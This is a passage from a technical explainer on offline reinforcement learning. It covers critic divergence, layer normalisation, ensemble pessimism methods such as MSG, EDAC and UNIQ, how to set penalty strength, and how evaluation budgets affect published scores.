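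Another sign is that the policy's actions move to the limits of the allowed range, such as 0 or 100% heater power. Far from the data, an ordinary network extrapolates almost in a straight line, so the most extreme actions tend to get the most extreme values. Layer normalisation weakens this effect by rescaling the signals inside the network. In a small example with two inputs and no layer normalisation, changing the estimate at one point changed the estimate at a distant point 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, the effect faded with distance. Weight decay and dropout, two standard regularisation methods, did not prevent divergence on walker2d.

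In a large antmaze task, Yue and colleagues trained a diffusion policy with an imitation term. With a weak term, the policy did well at first, but then the values diverged and the score fell to zero. Making the term 20 times stronger kept the values stable, but the policy never got through the maze. The weak term worked once the critics had layer normalisation. Averaged over six mazes, the score rose from 29.6 to 80.8, close to the 83.6 that MSG averaged with 64 critics.

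Layer normalisation doesn't replace missing data, however. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions in nine robot datasets, adding layer normalisation raised CQL's average score from about 6 to 33, which is still poor. With the full datasets, it made little difference.

In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later tested layer normalisation on SAC agents that could still explore, using very wide networks and four updates per step. On a walking robot, 17 of 32 runs without layer normalisation exceeded a limit on the critic's loss or values. None of the 32 runs with it did, but they ended with a lower median return. Nikulin and colleagues had also seen mixed results offline, where layer normalisation helped on hopper but reduced the score on halfcheetah.

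Bu and colleagues also tested whether early growth in log |Q| can serve as a warning. They measured its slope over the first 10,000 steps after a warm-up period and ranked the runs by it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect order, the ranking scored 0.78 on the walking robot and 0.98 on a four-legged one for predicting how soon runs would fail. A fixed threshold for |Q| would have worked less well, because 18 of the 33 walking runs that survived ended at or above the lowest level at which another run had failed. The slope is therefore most useful for comparing runs with identical settings. Its accuracy may not carry over to offline training, where the data don't change.

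Some methods now omit the uncertainty penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes one that trains a policy with 100 learned models of the environment. Adding an explicit penalty helped on some tasks but not on average. Reducing the number of models to 20 or 5 lowered the scores, often moderately. The policy receives the whole history of observations, so the result doesn't apply directly to an ensemble of critics.

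### Setting N, β or a quantile from the log

The strength of a penalty is meaningful only relative to the scale of the value estimates, so it should be set after the rewards and the network are fixed. An and colleagues found that normalising the rewards made the uncertainty penalty more stable on some datasets. Dividing all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, but adding a constant may change it if episodes can end early, because a positive constant rewards the policy for prolonging them.

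*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rescales the critics' loss. For each batch, the program computes the mean μ of the current estimates and their mean absolute deviation d from it, then normalises both the estimate q and the target y:

(q − μ)/d − (y − μ)/d = (q − y)/d

The mean cancels, so the loss is the usual squared error divided by d², and large values no longer cause disproportionately large updates. But the critics still move towards the same targets, and the rule still subtracts the same amount. This step can therefore stabilise training, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen β.

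For MSG, Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend starting with strong pessimism, with β at 4, 8 or more, and searching for a suitable weight α for the extra term similar to CQL's, which may be zero. They then suggest lowering β, and adjusting α if necessary, to see whether the policy improves. A larger β generally needs a smaller α, so that the two penalties aren't both strong. Narrow datasets and robots that fall over easily need a larger α. These values of β suit separate targets. With a shared target, the deductions would accumulate and become extreme.

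With the minimum rule, candidates for N should be far apart because the deduction grows slowly with N, so comparing 10 critics with 12 wastes computation. For a quantile, the critics' values on the fixed set of logged transitions are a useful guide. If one critic out of five produces values there that no logged return could support, the second-lowest estimate is a sensible choice. If none does, there is little reason to discard the lowest.

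The difficult step is deciding which of the resulting policies is best. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when buses should wait at stops to keep their spacing regular, selects settings by the average critic value at the end of training. It reports that four of the policies kept the buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online.

This criterion is risky for comparing degrees of pessimism. A larger β lowers the critics' values by design, so the least cautious run tends to have the highest average. In the variance-boosting test, the run with c = 50 would have looked best just before it overflowed. Before applying the criterion, a user should at least discard runs whose estimates exceed the achievable return or keep growing.

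Off-policy evaluation avoids part of this problem by estimating a finished policy's return from the log. In fitted Q evaluation, the program freezes the policy, trains a new critic for it without pessimism, and averages that critic's values over the starting states. This scores policies trained with different values of β in the same way. But the new critic still has to estimate values for actions that aren't in the log, so it can overestimate the returns of policies that rely on those actions.

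Importance sampling uses only observed returns, and weights each logged episode by how much more likely it would have been under the new policy than under the one that collected the data. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to take each action in an episode of 100 steps, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A few episodes can then determine the estimate.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that off-policy evaluation has its own settings, which researchers usually tune with access to the environment. They note that the main earlier study of fitted Q evaluation for this purpose found large overestimates in several domains, with no reliable way to recognise them.

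Their alternative, SOReL, trains an ensemble of models of the environment and runs the policy in each. It estimates the policy's return as the median across these runs, and the spread indicates how reliable the estimate is. On simulated robots, the estimate's average error was less than a quarter of that of fitted Q evaluation. A related method, TOReL, uses the models to choose settings for other algorithms, including IQL and ReBRAC. Fellows and colleagues report that TOReL did about as well as, or better than, tuning with trial episodes.

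This is the most promising of these approaches for someone who has only a log, but its accuracy depends partly on the models. If the log contains no data on 80% heater power, the models can all make similar wrong predictions there, just as critics can. An estimate from a separate set of models is still a useful check, because its errors may differ from the critics'.

### UNIQ's conformal calibration

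*UNIQ*, posted in June 2026, adapts the degree of caution to each state. It builds on IQL and lowers the expectile used to fit V(s) wherever an ensemble disagrees. To decide how much disagreement counts as large, *UNIQ* uses conformal prediction, a way of setting error limits without assuming a particular distribution:

1. Set aside 20% of the transitions for calibration.
2. Train three value functions at each of three expectiles, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
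3. For each calibration transition, compute the residual |r + γV(s′) − V(s)|, using the average of the value functions for expectile 0.7.
4. Let q̂ be the residual that about 90% of the others do not exceed.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the value functions at each state by q̂ to get u(s).
6. Choose an expectile close to 0.9 where u(s) is small and close to 0.5 where it is large.

If q̂ is 2, a state with a standard deviation of 0.5 has u = 0.25 and gets an expectile of 0.89. A state with a standard deviation of 3 has u = 1.5 and gets 0.53. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the standard deviations and residuals would ideally be ten times larger too, leaving u unchanged, so the calibration addresses the problem of reward scale.

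The guarantee behind step 4 requires the residuals to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 calibration residuals, q̂ is the 90th smallest. A new residual from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than q̂.

But the guarantee covers the residuals of logged transitions, averaged over all states. It doesn't cover any particular state, the states that a new policy will visit, or errors in the values themselves. If every value is too high by 5 and γ is 0.99, each residual changes by at most 0.05, so the error would hardly affect the calibration. A limit on residuals also doesn't become a limit on disagreement when one is divided by the other. *UNIQ* acknowledges that q̂ is an overall scale and not a guarantee for each state. Training also changes the value functions after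 each calibration, so the program recomputes q̂ every 5,000 steps.

On nine robot datasets, *UNIQ* averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 83.5 for SAC-N, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. The other methods' scores come from earlier publications. *UNIQ* scored higher than IQL on all nine, but the ablations cast doubt on how much of the gain comes from the calibration.

This is because *UNIQ* also subtracts β standard deviations from the next state's value in each target, and the calibration doesn't affect this penalty. The next table shows how β affects the results on hopper's medium-replay data and the average over four datasets.

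| Version | β | Hopper medium-replay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With calibration | 0 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| With calibration | 0.5 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| With calibration | 1 | 13.7 | 48.0 |
| With calibration | 2 | 16.7 | 45.3 |
| Without calibration | 1 | 16.1 | 45.2 |

*UNIQ* credits the calibration with raising the hopper score from 16.1 to 59.3, but the version that scored 59.3 also set β = 0, which removes the penalty. With β = 1 in both versions, the calibrated one scored slightly lower on hopper and about 3 points higher on average, so removing the penalty evidently mattered much more than the calibration. A version with a single value function, and therefore no ensemble disagreement, averaged 59.1, almost the same as the full method's 59.4. Each ablation used only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

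The full method uses β = 0 on two datasets and 0.5 on the other seven. *UNIQ* says that this choice relied on returns in the held-out data, without access to the environment. But those returns come from the old policies that produced the data, and the paper gives no formula for estimating a new policy's return from them. For now, the calibration is a reasonable way to put disagreement on a common scale, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing β.

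### Evaluation budgets and published scores

Some users can run a few trial episodes before deployment, and the best method may depend on how many they can run. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021), by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, reanalysed published results for different numbers of trial policies. In one comparison, the ranking of two algorithms, CRR and BREMEN, reversed once a user could try eight policies.

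Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead, because one episode gives only a noisy measure of a policy's performance. Their simulated user has eight trained policies and chooses which to try next with a bandit algorithm, which balances repeating promising options against testing uncertain ones. More episodes usually led to a better choice, but on hopper's medium data the choice sometimes got worse at first. Some of ReBRAC's policies, which they call distractor policies, had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum.

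For example, suppose one policy always scores 70, while five others each score 100 in 40% of episodes and 30 in the rest, for an average of 58. After one episode each, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five looks better than the reliable policy. A user with a small budget should therefore run several episodes for each of a few policies before trying many settings once each.

Published scores usually rely on far more trial episodes. Jackson and colleagues point out that many offline RL papers report results after extensive tuning in the simulator, which amounts to choosing a policy after an unlimited number of trial episodes. The amount of tuning also differs between papers. An and colleagues searched three ensemble sizes and three diversity weights for EDAC, while Ghasemipour and colleagues reported the best of eight combinations of settings for MSG.

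Choosing the best result also introduces the same bias as choosing the highest estimate. If ten settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, the best will look about 7.7 points better than it is, on average. To make comparisons fairer, Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting, and require the ranges to stay the same for every dataset.

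EDAC's results on hopper give an idea of how much tuning can matter. With 50 critics and one value of η for all six datasets, the average scores are as follows:

| η | Average over six hopper datasets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1 |
| 0.5 | 88.5 |
| 1 | 89.3 |
| 2 | 87.0 |
| 5 | 70.7 |
| Chosen separately for each dataset | 92.4 |

Choosing η for each dataset gained only about 3 points over a constant η of 1, but a poor constant lowered the score by 20 to 45 points. Most of EDAC's published performance on hopper therefore depends on knowing a suitable range for η rather than the exact best setting, and An and colleagues needed the simulator to find that range.
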